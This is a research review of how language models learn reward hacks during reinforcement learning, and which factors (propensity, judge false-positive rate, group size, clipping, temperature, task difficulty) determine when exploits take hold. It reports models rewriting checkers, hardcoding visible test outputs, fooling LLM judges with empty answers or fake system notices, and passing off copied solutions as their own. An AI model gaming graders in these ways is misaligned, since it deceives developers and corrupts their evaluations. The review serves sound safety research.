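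EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments separate knowledge from propensity more cleanly. They used 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit for training and 13 other kinds for testing. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b each found about 35% of them. The wide gap between the two models described in the previous section appeared only without that request, so they had roughly equal skill at finding exploits but differed greatly in how readily they used it.

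Even a tiny tendency to use an exploit can be enough for the model to discover it during training. If the documents raise the rate of `conftest.py` exploits from zero to one in several thousand, a run of ordinary length will include some that the grader can reward.

### What it took to get the exploits going

At first, documents alone didn't reliably produce exploits, even in Olmo. The Institute reports that before exploits appeared reliably, it moved all its models to harder problems, and for the document-trained ones it also used larger groups and a higher upper clipping limit. The write-up doesn't explain how these settings help, but one can work it out from the update rule.

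The Institute first trained on a dataset called APPS, then switched to the much harder CodeContests and removed problems until Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong commercial model, solved only about 5% of those left. This helped most with the more capable models. On a problem that a model solves 5% of the time, an exploit in a group of eight rollouts has about a 70% chance of being the only success, which gives it an advantage of about 2.5. On a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, there is about a 21% chance that all seven other rollouts also succeed, in which case all eight get the same reward and the exploit has no advantage. In most of the remaining cases, five or six of the others solve the problem honestly, which shrinks the exploit's advantage. Lyu and colleagues use the same reasoning to help explain which loopholes get found.

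**Larger groups.** A bigger group has a better chance of containing a rare exploit. If a model exploits once in 1,000 rollouts, a group of 8 contains an exploit 0.8% of the time and a group of 32 about 3.2% of the time. The reward for a lone success also grows. In a group of G with a single success, its advantage is

(G − 1) / √G

which is 2.5 for a group of 8, 3.75 for 16 and 5.5 for 32. The software averages the update over all rollouts, so extra rollouts don't simply add up. Once averaged, the expected push towards a rare exploit grows roughly with the square root of the group size, as long as honest successes are also rare. Quadrupling the group slightly more than doubles the push.

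Raising the upper clipping limit mainly lets rare tokens gain probability faster, and an exploit that a model seldom uses has to begin with a rare token. Clipping stops a positive advantage from raising a token's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes the limit. With a limit of 1.2, a token at 0.1% probability reaches the limit at 0.12%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because 100% is only 1.11 times 90%.

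To get from 0.1% to 50%, a token's probability has to grow 500-fold. If every update reached the limit, this would take 35 updates with an illustrative limit of 1.2, or 16 with a limit of 1.5. In practice, most updates contain no example of a rare exploit, so the few that do need to be able to move the model further. DAPO allows this because it has separate upper and lower limits, so experimenters can raise the upper limit without loosening the lower one.

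The Institute describes group size and the clipping limit as ways to encourage exploration, but only the larger groups give the model more attempts. The other two changes increase the effect of each success on the model. The Institute made these changes together with others, so nobody knows which of them Olmo needed.

### Changing the hint or the permission

Several smaller experiments varied the wording of the prompt. The Institute tried different ways of describing the exploit to Olmo 32B, including the full exploit code, a detailed explanation in English and a subtle hint. The detailed explanation led to exploits most consistently.

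It is surprising that English worked better than code for getting exploits started, because a model with the code in its prompt only has to copy it. The researchers had worried that a model given the code might learn to copy it and nothing more general, and they were choosing prompts partly with later misbehaviour in mind. They don't say why English worked better, and with one model and few runs per setting, some of the difference could be chance.

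Another experiment kept the description and changed only the ending of the prompt across six training runs of Olmo 7B, all with a KL penalty of 0.02. One prompt had no special ending and another had a neutral one. Two had permissive endings, one asking for exploits and the other calling them acceptable. Of the remaining two, one told the model not to exploit the tests and the other called doing so misaligned. The model learned the exploits in all six runs, soonest with the permissive endings and latest when the prompt did not ask for them.

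All six prompts described the same exploits, so the model had the same knowledge in every run and only its willingness to use it should have differed. The exploits appeared in every run, but sooner with some prompts than with others. This is what one would expect if the wording affects only how often the model uses the exploits at the start of training, and if it used them often enough in every case for training to reinforce them. Each prompt ending was run only once, so the exact order of the slower runs deserves little weight.

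Yudelson and Ivanov added a stern notice that exploits were unacceptable in the middle of training, when their models were already exploiting the tasks. Rewards and exploit rates dropped for a while and then climbed back. The models never mentioned the notice in their reasoning. One version of the notice listed overwriting test cases, patching the grader and hardcoding expected outputs, which could have suggested these exploits to a model, though these models hardly needed suggestions by then.

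### A few bad examples from a stronger model

Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, a practice known as distillation, and some of those answers may be exploits. *Countdown-Code* tests what happens when they are. This is a more realistic case for a commercial model, which developers are unlikely to deliberately train on 70,000 articles about `conftest.py`.

The task is an arithmetic game. The model gets a few numbers and a target, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 with a target of 57, and has to write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It receives one file for its expression and another with the function that checks the expression, and it must return both, so it can edit the checker. The reward depends on whether the returned files pass, while the hidden measure evaluates the expression against the original numbers and target.

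To make the distillation data, the researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the checker, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were exploits. Without being asked to, o4-mini had cheated in some cases where it couldn't find a solution, for instance by making the checker return `True`.

The researchers first trained eight small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning without any of this data. Six of them got better at the game and didn't exploit the checker. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit it on their own. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B failed to reach 57, settled for an expression equal to 175, and changed the target in the file to 175. This takes little planning, and a model could do the same thing while trying to submit its best attempt and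 keep the file consistent.

Next, the researchers used the o4-mini data to fine-tune the models that had stayed honest, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Exploit rates started near zero, but several began to rise within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly exploited the checker.

There is good evidence that the bad examples caused this. When the researchers removed the exploits from the data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on what was left and ran the same reinforcement learning, the exploit rate stayed near zero throughout. The model ended up solving about 78% of the problems honestly, more than in any other condition. The model fine-tuned on the unfiltered data also used exploits that closely resembled its teacher's. Nearly all of them rewrote the checking function, whereas all the exploits Qwen2.5-3B found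 on its own changed the target.

The Institute's 70,000 documents, which had no effect on the GPT-OSS models, describe exploits in general, whereas each of the 190 examples is an exploit of this exact task in the same format. The examples therefore teach the model what to write when it would be useful. A fine-tuned model that reproduced its training data exactly would exploit the checker in 1.2% of rollouts. These runs use 256 rollouts per step, so that rate would produce about three exploits in the first step alone.

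#### How many bad examples it takes

In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. In all three models, the exploit rate took longest to rise sharply when the share of exploits was 5%. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% with every share, so the share only affected how soon it got there. For the two Qwen models, the share also affected the final rate. With 5% exploits, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while with 10% or 20% both reached 45–52%.

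Llama-3.2-3B's results suggest that the proportion of bad examples matters more than their number. The model exploited less than 20% of the time after seeing about 190 bad examples among 15,599 (1.2%), and about 80% of the time after seeing 100 among 2,000 (5%). The size of the fine-tuning set also differs, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the effect clearly doesn't depend on the number of bad examples alone. The researchers note that this differs from earlier work on data poisoning, which found that a fixed number of bad examples is enough to poison a model regardless of dataset size.

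Qwen2.5-3B exploited fewer problems when it was fine-tuned first, a result *Countdown-Code* doesn't discuss. Without fine-tuning, it learned to exploit about 60% of problems. After fine-tuning on data with 5% exploits, it levelled off at 19%. The other 95% of the examples showed honest solutions, and learning to solve the game probably left the model with fewer problems on which changing the target was its best option. Fine-tuning data can evidently encourage and discourage exploitation at the same time.

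#### Prompts that forbid or describe the exploit

*Countdown-Code* also varied the prompt during reinforcement learning, using the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt described the loophole and told the model that using it would make the test pass, the model exploited it almost 100% of the time. Without that description at test time, the exploits nearly disappeared. The model had largely learned to exploit the checker when the prompt mentions the loophole.

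Prompts that told the model not to edit the checker kept the exploit rate below 20%, which looks very different from the Institute's results. But the share of problems solved honestly fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder one. A model that neither solves problems nor exploits the checker isn't much evidence that a prohibition works. The two experiments also may not measure the same thing, because the fine-tuned model already had a habit of exploiting the checker, while the Institute's models had to start from a description in the prompt.

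### Do these exploits carry over to other tasks?

To see whether the cheating carried over to other tasks, *Countdown-Code* tested its models, without further training, on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether answers that passed the visible tests did so by cheating.

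Among answers that passed, the share of exploits rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On a harder set of LeetCode problems, the final rates were only 10–14%. The models had learned to rewrite the checker in the arithmetic game, but here they mostly wrote the answers to the visible tests into their code. One problem was to find the largest divisor of a number that is smaller than the number itself. Both visible tests used prime numbers, for which the answer is 1, and Qwen2.5-7B submitted a function that always returns 1.

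*Countdown-Code* concludes that the models had picked up a disposition to exploit graders, not just one trick. The change of method supports this, but the new prompts had the same two-file format as the arithmetic game and the same reminder that only passing the test earns a reward, so the setting was very familiar to the models. GPT-5-nano's judgments also agreed only moderately to substantially with those of humans. The percentages cover only answers that passed the visible tests. If training on arithmetic made a model worse at ordinary programming, fewer honest answers would pass, and the share of exploits would rise even if their number didn't. The researchers chose this measure because a model that fails everything would otherwise look perfectly honest.

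### When the prompt contains the answer

The easiest exploit to discover is an answer that has leaked into the prompt. In the environment that Wang and colleagues built, the answer to a maths problem appears as its ID number. The grader correctly accepts this answer, so the model only has to copy a number from the prompt, which language models do all the time. It doesn't need to understand how grading works or write code that interferes with it.

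Wang and colleagues measured how quickly Qwen2.5-7B learned to use a leaked answer. When the answer was given directly, the model earned nearly full reward within a few training steps. They then made the leak harder to use by replacing the answer with a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 in place of 12. Leaks that took one, two or three calculation steps to work out needed progressively more training, presumably because fewer early rollouts worked out the leaked number and used it, but all of them reached nearly full reward. These main runs used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the step counts aren't comparable with those of the GRPO experiments.

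In another experiment, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B learned to use leaked answers when they were present, even though only about a quarter of the problems, all from the same source, contained them. That is still a far larger share than the average kind of exploit has in EleutherAI's djinn.

Forbidding cheating had even less effect when Wang and colleagues tested it than it had in the Institute's experiments. They put the solution to each programming problem in the prompt, told the model not to cheat, and asked it to admit using the hint if it did. The model was already exploiting the hint at the earliest point in training that they checked, and its reasoning usually presented the copied solution as its own work.

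These runs provide little evidence about how a model discovers an exploit it wouldn't otherwise use. Wang and colleagues say they didn't thoroughly study whether their models already used leaked answers before training. If the models did, there was nothing to discover, and reinforcement learning only made a common behavior universal.

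## How often must a model produce an exploit by chance before training picks it up?

A model rarely learns an exploit from producing it once by chance. In experiments where rewarded exploits can be counted, training had to reward an exploit dozens or hundreds of times before the model used it regularly. The model's initial likelihood of producing an exploit therefore affects both whether the exploit appears during a run and how fast its rewards add up.

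### The chance that an exploit appears

Suppose a model produces an exploit with probability p in each rollout, and training on everything else leaves p unchanged. A run of n rollouts then contains the exploit at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

At the start of training, Qwen3-4B overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of rollouts. At that rate, a run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each would contain about 46 exploits or attempts. Rarer exploits may never appear in a run of that length.

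| Propensity | Average wait | Chance of appearing within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 4 steps | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 steps | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 391 steps | 40% |
| 1 in a million | 3,906 steps | 5% |

The chance that an exploit appears at least once reaches 95% when the expected number of appearances, np, is 3. For these 51,200 rollouts, that means a propensity of about 1 in 17,000. By the same rule, a developer who finds no exploit in 4,000 samples before training can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the propensity is below 3 in 4,000. An exploit just under that limit would appear about 38 times in the run.

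### Fourteen worthless answers and seven judges

For training to pick up an exploit, the model must produce it and the exploit must earn reward. Lyu and colleagues designed their study to measure these two conditions separately. They used 14 kinds of worthless answer that had fooled language-model judges in earlier work. Some are nearly empty, such as a lone opening brace, the word "True" or the phrase "Thought process:" with nothing after it. Others assert that the answer is right ("C'est correct") or imitate a system notice ordering the judge to approve.

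For each pattern, they submitted a typical example as the answer to 471 maths problems and counted how often each of seven judges accepted it. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted the brace on 63% of the problems, while xVerify-0.5B accepted each pattern on at most 0.4%. A bigger judge wasn't necessarily safer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by far the largest judge, accepted the brace on 85%, though it rejected nearly everything else.

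Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model fit any of the 14 patterns, so they made the patterns more common before training. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless ones that fit the patterns. They built three starting models, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. A given judge was equally easy to fool in all three cases, and only the model's tendency to write each pattern changed.

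They then sampled 4,000 answers from each starting model, on each of two sets of problems, to measure the propensities. From these they calculated the exposure, stated here per training step:

exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate

In one later run, for example, the starting model wrote "answer explanations", which declare the answer correct and promise a proof, in 1.40% of its rollouts. The judge accepted 90% of them, so the exposure was 3.2 rewarded exploits per step. The model wrote the fake system notice more often, in 1.87% of rollouts, but the judge accepted only 30% of these, so the exposure was 1.4. Lyu and colleagues recorded every exposure before training began.

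### Which pattern the model exploits first

The main experiment consisted of 33 runs with seeded models and three with unseeded controls, each 300 steps long, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs, all on problems that the model found hard. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of propensity and false-positive rate. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it had the highest value on neither factor.

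The false-positive rate does better at predicting whether a pattern takes hold at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen pattern that took hold had higher exposure than one that didn't 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate and 85% for propensity. The false-positive rate does well here because most judges rejected many of the patterns almost every time, so those patterns can be ruled out immediately.

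A judge's accuracy on genuine answers predicted exploitation worse than chance, at 38%. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which was fine-tuned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, graded genuine answers more accurately than that model did (97.9% against 93.3%). But on hard problems, the model in training exploited R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B in all three runs and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in only one.

The 12-out-of-12 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs started from only three models and the seeding largely fixed the propensities in each. The 14 patterns also replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than one would expect in real data. Lyu and colleagues addressed both problems with six more runs, each from its own starting model. In these they seeded only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had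 the higher exposure and the other had the higher propensity or false-positive rate. The table shows one run for each of the three pairs.

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure per step | Which took hold first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | this one, at step 60 |
| Answer explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | |
| Opening brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | this one, at step 40 |
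| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | |
| Answer explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | this one, at step 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | |

The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. However, Lyu and colleagues trained only starting models in which the leading pattern had at least 1.3 times the runner-up's exposure, and in the runs they did train, it had more than twice as much. They dropped a fourth pair because its ranking was too uncertain. The result is good evidence that both factors matter, but it provides little evidence about which pattern wins when their exposures are close.

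### Blocking one pattern

In four runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated an earlier run but added a rule that rejected one pattern whatever the judge decided, to imitate a developer patching a loophole. In two of them they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which looks like the obvious one to fix, and the model settled on the same pattern as in the earlier run. In the other two they blocked the pattern the model had settled on, and another took its place, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

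Exposure named the new winner in three of the four runs. The exception shows a gap in the formula. Exposure pointed to the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of all the starting model's answers. An exploit gains on average only if it earns reward more often than the other rollouts in its group, so this one had hardly any advantage and its use stayed flat. Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that allows for this, where q is the judge's acceptance rate for the starting model's answers:

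propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

With these numbers, the second factor is only 0.09 for the fake notice, compared with 0.80 for the "advanced algorithms" claim that won. The corrected score also failed to predict the winner, since it was highest for answer explanations. Their exposure was almost the same as the winner's (2.15 against 2.04), so chance may have decided which exploit won that run.

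### Hundreds of rewards before onset

Each pattern that took hold in the main runs had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before its onset. If training needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, and the rewards arrive at a rate set by exposure, then doubling the exposure should halve the wait. The 12 first onsets fit that well. The curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted works out to

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

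which is very nearly one over exposure. At an exposure of 2 the curve gives an onset around step 138, and at 4 around step 67. The margin of error is wide, from about half the predicted step to nearly twice. All six onsets in the two-pattern runs fell inside it, though they came at only 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The winners there collected rewards at two to three times their starting rate, because each reward made the next one more likely.

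No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, but this minimum depends partly on how long Lyu and colleagues trained. According to their curve, an exposure of 1 leads to onset around step 280, just before the runs ended. Weaker patterns would probably have taken hold in a longer run.

The experiment would have had to run much longer to catch an unseeded exploit. Even if a judge had accepted all 19 worthless answers in the 174,760 samples, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 per step. At that exposure, the curve puts onset after more than 11,000 steps, although nobody knows whether it holds that far outside the range of the data. None of the three unseeded controls showed any exploitation within 300 steps. In another unseeded run, against the easily fooled R1-Distill-Verifier, the model wrote five worthless answers in 76,800 rollouts, but training didn't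 pick up the exploit.

The study shows which loophole comes to dominate once a model already uses several a few times per step. Lyu and colleagues say that seeding doesn't imitate natural fine-tuning data or how exploits arise spontaneously. They also studied only one small model, and a larger one might produce patterns that their 14 detectors don't cover.

### Is any exploit too rare?

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells model-training services, claims that there is "no rarity floor": a rare exploit just takes longer. Its authors trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, for 100 steps with 128 rollouts each. They made the reward a weighted sum of two parts:

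reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

The visible score measured how well the answer followed the prompt. The hidden score was 1 if the answer contained a secret word, which the prompt never mentioned, and 0 otherwise. In most runs the word was "silver" and the prompt listed rules, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. For the rarity test, the prompt asked only for a story about an ancient forest, and the experimenters trained a separate model for each secret word.

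| Secret word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The table shows that a word which almost never appears at first can end up in half of all stories, but not that this can happen to any word, however rare. At 128 rollouts per step, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps at its starting rate, nearly as often as Qwen3-4B's test overwrite appeared in its larger batches. An exploit with a propensity of one in a million would appear less than 1/1,500 as often as "Tuesday". The post argues that any exploit with a nonzero probability will eventually be amplified, but language models give almost any text some nonzero probability, and without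 a time limit no training run could disprove the claim.

The starting rates are also imprecise. After rounding, all six are whole multiples of 1/640, which would fit a sample of five batches of 128 stories. In that sample, "Tuesday" would have appeared once, "Copper" twice and "Ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so even the order of the three rarest words is uncertain.

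Prime Intellect also reports that above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saves 3 to 5 steps, and that the relationship flattens below 1%. A constant saving per doubling is what one would expect if the word's share grew by the same factor at every step. The evidence for it is thin, because only three words lie above 1% and one of them, "Whisper", was past the halfway mark before training started. Going from "Midnight" to "Forgotten" saves 3 steps per doubling, which fits. Below 1% the numbers don't flatten in any consistent way:

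- from "Tuesday" to "Copper", one doubling saves more than 55 steps;
- from "Copper" to "Ocean", about half a doubling saves one step;
- from "Ocean" to "Midnight", each doubling saves about 15.

The model may also have been slow to learn the rarest word because it was hard to fit into the stories. "Copper" fits easily into a story about a forest, as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and training on it barely changed the rest of the vocabulary. "Tuesday" doesn't fit, so the model had to write a different kind of story to include it, and "iron" became 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points more common. The experimenters picked words that ranged from close to distant in meaning, and the rarer words were also harder to fit in, so we can't separate the two effects using the table.

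This exploit was also easy to reinforce. The hidden check always detected the word, so the false-positive rate was in effect 100%, and the model could add the word and still write a good story. Prime Intellect has some commercial interest in showing that cheap experiments on small models are informative, since it used the same post to launch a scheme offering free runs on its training platform and more than $5,000 in prizes. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to repeat them.

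### A prompt that forbade the topic

The same post describes an experiment that compared three versions of a prompt, with "silver" as the secret word. One told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, another told it that it could optimize for any scoring patterns, and a third, neutral version had no extra instruction. The table gives the step at which the share of answers containing "silver" passed one half and stayed there.

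| Prompt | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids metals | 41 | 53 |
| Permits optimizing for any scoring pattern | 51 | not within 100 steps |
| Neutral | 64 | 66 |

The prompt that forbade metals led to the fastest takeover in both models. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes related words, including "silver", more likely, and that the "do not" has less effect than the topic. The prohibition may therefore have raised the propensity. The experimenters could easily test this by counting how often each prompt produces "silver" before training, but the post doesn't include that count. The 13-step difference in the larger model could also be due to chance.

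This result differs from that of the UK AI Security Institute's experiment on prompt endings, in which permissive endings led to exploits soonest. All of the Institute's prompts described the exploits in detail, so a prohibition couldn't give the model any new information about them. In Prime Intellect's experiment, only the prohibition contained a hint about the secret word.

### Why the same propensity can lead to different onsets

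The number of rewards that training needs to pick up an exploit varies from case to case. Multiplying the exploit's starting rate by the onset step gives a rough count of the rewards it would have collected if its rate had not grown. This count is about 20 for Qwen3-4B's test overwrite, since exploits outnumbered correct answers after 80 to 100 steps. It is 18 for "Copper" and 26 for "Ocean". It is about 280 for the patterns Lyu and colleagues studied, even though they used the lowest threshold for onset.

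The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, probably explains much of the gap. It was 0.000001 in that study and a hundred times higher, 0.0001, in Prime Intellect's. Deng and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models on the `run_tests()` loophole, used 0.00007 by default. The comparison is loose because they trained only a small set of added parameters, and the tasks and models differ. Still, when each update is larger, fewer rewarded exploits are enough for training to pick up the behavior.

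Deng and colleagues give the most direct evidence that propensity alone doesn't determine the onset of exploitation, which they define as the point where half of a run's rollouts are exploits. In 325 runs with two sizes of Qwen3, nearly all on this loophole, a starting model with a higher exploit rate could take longer to reach onset. Changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts per problem also moved the onset for the same starting model. When they lowered the learning rate to 0.00003, their simulator's median onset matched the real one exactly. But they record the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches one half, so the match probably means that at least half of those runs never got there.

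Runs with identical settings also differ, because each samples its rollouts at random. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the median onset of another five with the same settings, the estimate was off by about 24% on average. A single run per condition, which is all that several studies in this field have the resources for, is therefore a poor basis for comparing onsets that are close together.

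Exploitation tended to start earlier with more rollouts per problem. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a better chance of discovering a rare exploit. That can't be the main reason if their Qwen3-4B starts with an exploit rate close to the 0.09% that Wong and colleagues measured, because the first exploit would then appear within a few steps anyway. The largest setting had 64 rollouts per problem and 1,024 per step, four times the usual number, so it produced four times as many exploits per step. Each lone success also gets a larger advantage in a larger group. Both effects would help the model learn an exploit faster once it has found it.

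Frequency can also mislead when one count covers several behaviours. Deng and colleagues planted a second loophole, in which the grader checks only the example tests printed in the prompt. Most early answers that pass only these tests are ordinary faulty solutions, and far fewer write in the expected outputs. Copying the outputs still ends up dominating because it works on every problem, so training can strengthen it across the whole set, while a faulty solution passes by luck on one problem.

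### Temperature and other sampling settings

How often a model produces an exploit by chance depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. A lower temperature makes sampling favour likely tokens more strongly. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 0.1% chance of writing the token that begins an exploit, and otherwise always writes one other token. The chance rises to about 1% at temperature 1.5, and falls to about 1 in 19,000 at 0.7 and about one in a million at 0.5. A modest change in temperature can therefore determine whether an exploit appears in a run at all.

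Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed certain loopholes. They rewarded Qwen3-30B-A3B for plans that scored well under the old rules, and a second model simulated the results of each plan. They did not tell Qwen to look for loopholes. They measured recall, the share of the later amendments that would have blocked at least one of Qwen's plans. They varied the temperature in three cases, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy.

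| Temperature | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Sampling at higher temperatures found more loopholes, as expected from the arithmetic, but the differences are small. Recall in each case moves in steps of 0.1, so each case probably has ten amendments, and the whole range from 0.57 to 0.80 would be a difference of seven amendments out of 30. The insider-trading case doesn't follow the trend, with a recall of 0.60 at temperature 0.5 and 0.50 at 1.5.

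The experiment also provided little evidence about rare exploits, since each run had only 60 rollouts. A plan that the model writes once in a thousand attempts would have had about a 6% chance of appearing in a run. Across all 32 historical cases, 60 plans from the untrained model covered 54% of the amendments, so most of these loopholes were evidently easy to find. Training with the same number of rollouts raised coverage to 61%.

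Two other common settings, top-p and top-k, can create the rarity floor that Prime Intellect denies, because they can make an exploit impossible to sample in training even when the model gives it a nonzero probability. With top-p sampling at 0.95, the software considers only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. In the example above, the other token takes up 99.9%, so the exploit's first token would never be drawn, however long the run. With top-k sampling at 20, the software considers only the 20 most likely tokens at each point. Liu and colleagues used a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20, Deng and colleagues used a top-p of 0.95, and Lyu and colleagues used no top-p cut-off.

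### Does training only strengthen what the model already does?

Research on honest problem-solving supports the idea that the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it.

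On a set of competition problems, the untrained model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it already gives occasionally. Learning from a stronger model's answers, however, did let a model solve new problems. Similarly, in *Countdown-Code*, a few examples from a stronger model were enough to introduce an exploit that most of the small models hadn't found by themselves.

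If the same holds for exploits, a developer could list the likely ones by sampling the starting model heavily. But what a model "already writes" depends on how many times it is sampled. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomical number of attempts even random text would contain the right answer, and their own claims rest on at most about a thousand attempts per problem. A training run has tens of thousands of rollouts, so it can reinforce a behaviour that a thousand attempts would miss, provided the behaviour works on many problems. Their conclusion is also disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

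Yue and colleagues also found that the model had more problems it never solved after training than before, so some of its rare successes had disappeared. Rare exploits can disappear in the same way. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the seeded patterns faded from the model's answers unless the judge accepted them. The calculation at the start of this section keeps p constant until the first reward. If p falls as the model gives more honest answers, an exploit that hasn't appeared in the first few dozen steps becomes less likely to appear later, and the 5% estimate for a one-in-a-million exploit is too high.

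## Why does task difficulty affect whether an exploit takes over?

GRPO reinforces a rewarded exploit most strongly when the honest attempts at the same problem fail, and very little when most of them succeed. An exploit can therefore take over on hard problems and fail to spread on easier ones, even if the model writes it and the grader accepts it equally often on both.

### What an exploit gains on average

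The corrected score in the previous section multiplies propensity by a second factor, which is roughly the exploit's average advantage once rejections are counted:

(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

In the table, q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. It is 21% for hard problems and 64% for easy ones, which are typical values in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues described below.

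| How often the judge accepts the exploit | Average advantage, hard problems | Average advantage, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.22 | −0.71 |
| 63% | 1.03 | −0.02 |
| 90% | 1.69 | 0.54 |

An exploit that works 63% of the time is strongly reinforced on hard problems, where ordinary attempts succeed much less often. On easy problems it does no better than an ordinary attempt, so training does not favour it.

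### The same judges on easy and hard problems

Lyu and colleagues had the untrained model attempt each of 21,845 maths problems eight times. They put problems it solved once or twice in a hard set and those it solved five to seven times in an easy set. They then did 12 pairs of training runs. The runs in each pair used the same judge, starting model and random seed, and differed only in the problem set.

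In seven of the 12 pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard set but not on the easy set. In the other five, no exploit took hold on either set. If difficulty made no difference, there would be about a 1.6% chance that all seven differences were in the same direction.

During the first ten steps, the exploitable judges accepted 19–23% of answers on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard set, about 2.6 times its advantage of 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy set. The judges accepted 14.7% of the worthless answers on both sets, so they weren't stricter on the easy one.

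The ratio of 2.6 probably understates the effect. On the easy set, some patterns had an exposure of up to 9.4 rewarded exploits per step, almost five times the lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold on the hard set. According to the curve in the previous section, an exposure of 9.4 should lead to onset around step 28. Even if weaker rewards made onset take 2.6 times as long, it would come around step 73 of 300, but none of these patterns took hold. The average advantage explains this better. On easy problems, the judges accepted most of these patterns about as often as an ordinary answer, so the rejections cancelled out the rewards.

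The effect doesn't depend on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without it, an accepted exploit would still have about twice as large an advantage on the hard set.

Lyu and colleagues also drew the two sets from two collections of problems in different proportions. They found a similar gap in acceptance within one of the collections, 18–22% versus 53–59%. But they never trained a model on hard and easy problems from a single collection, so something other than difficulty could have contributed to the difference in exploitation. Neither set includes problems that the model failed in all eight attempts, where an exploit would have almost no competition from honest solutions.

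### Rationing the honest reward

*From Rebound to Remedy* took all its problems from LeetCode, so they don't differ in source. The experimenters allowed two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, to rewrite the tests. Code earned half a point for compiling and three more points for passing every test. On medium and hard problems, both models came to rely on exploits, which made up 99.9% of Phi-4-mini's test answers and 78.9% of Llama's after training.

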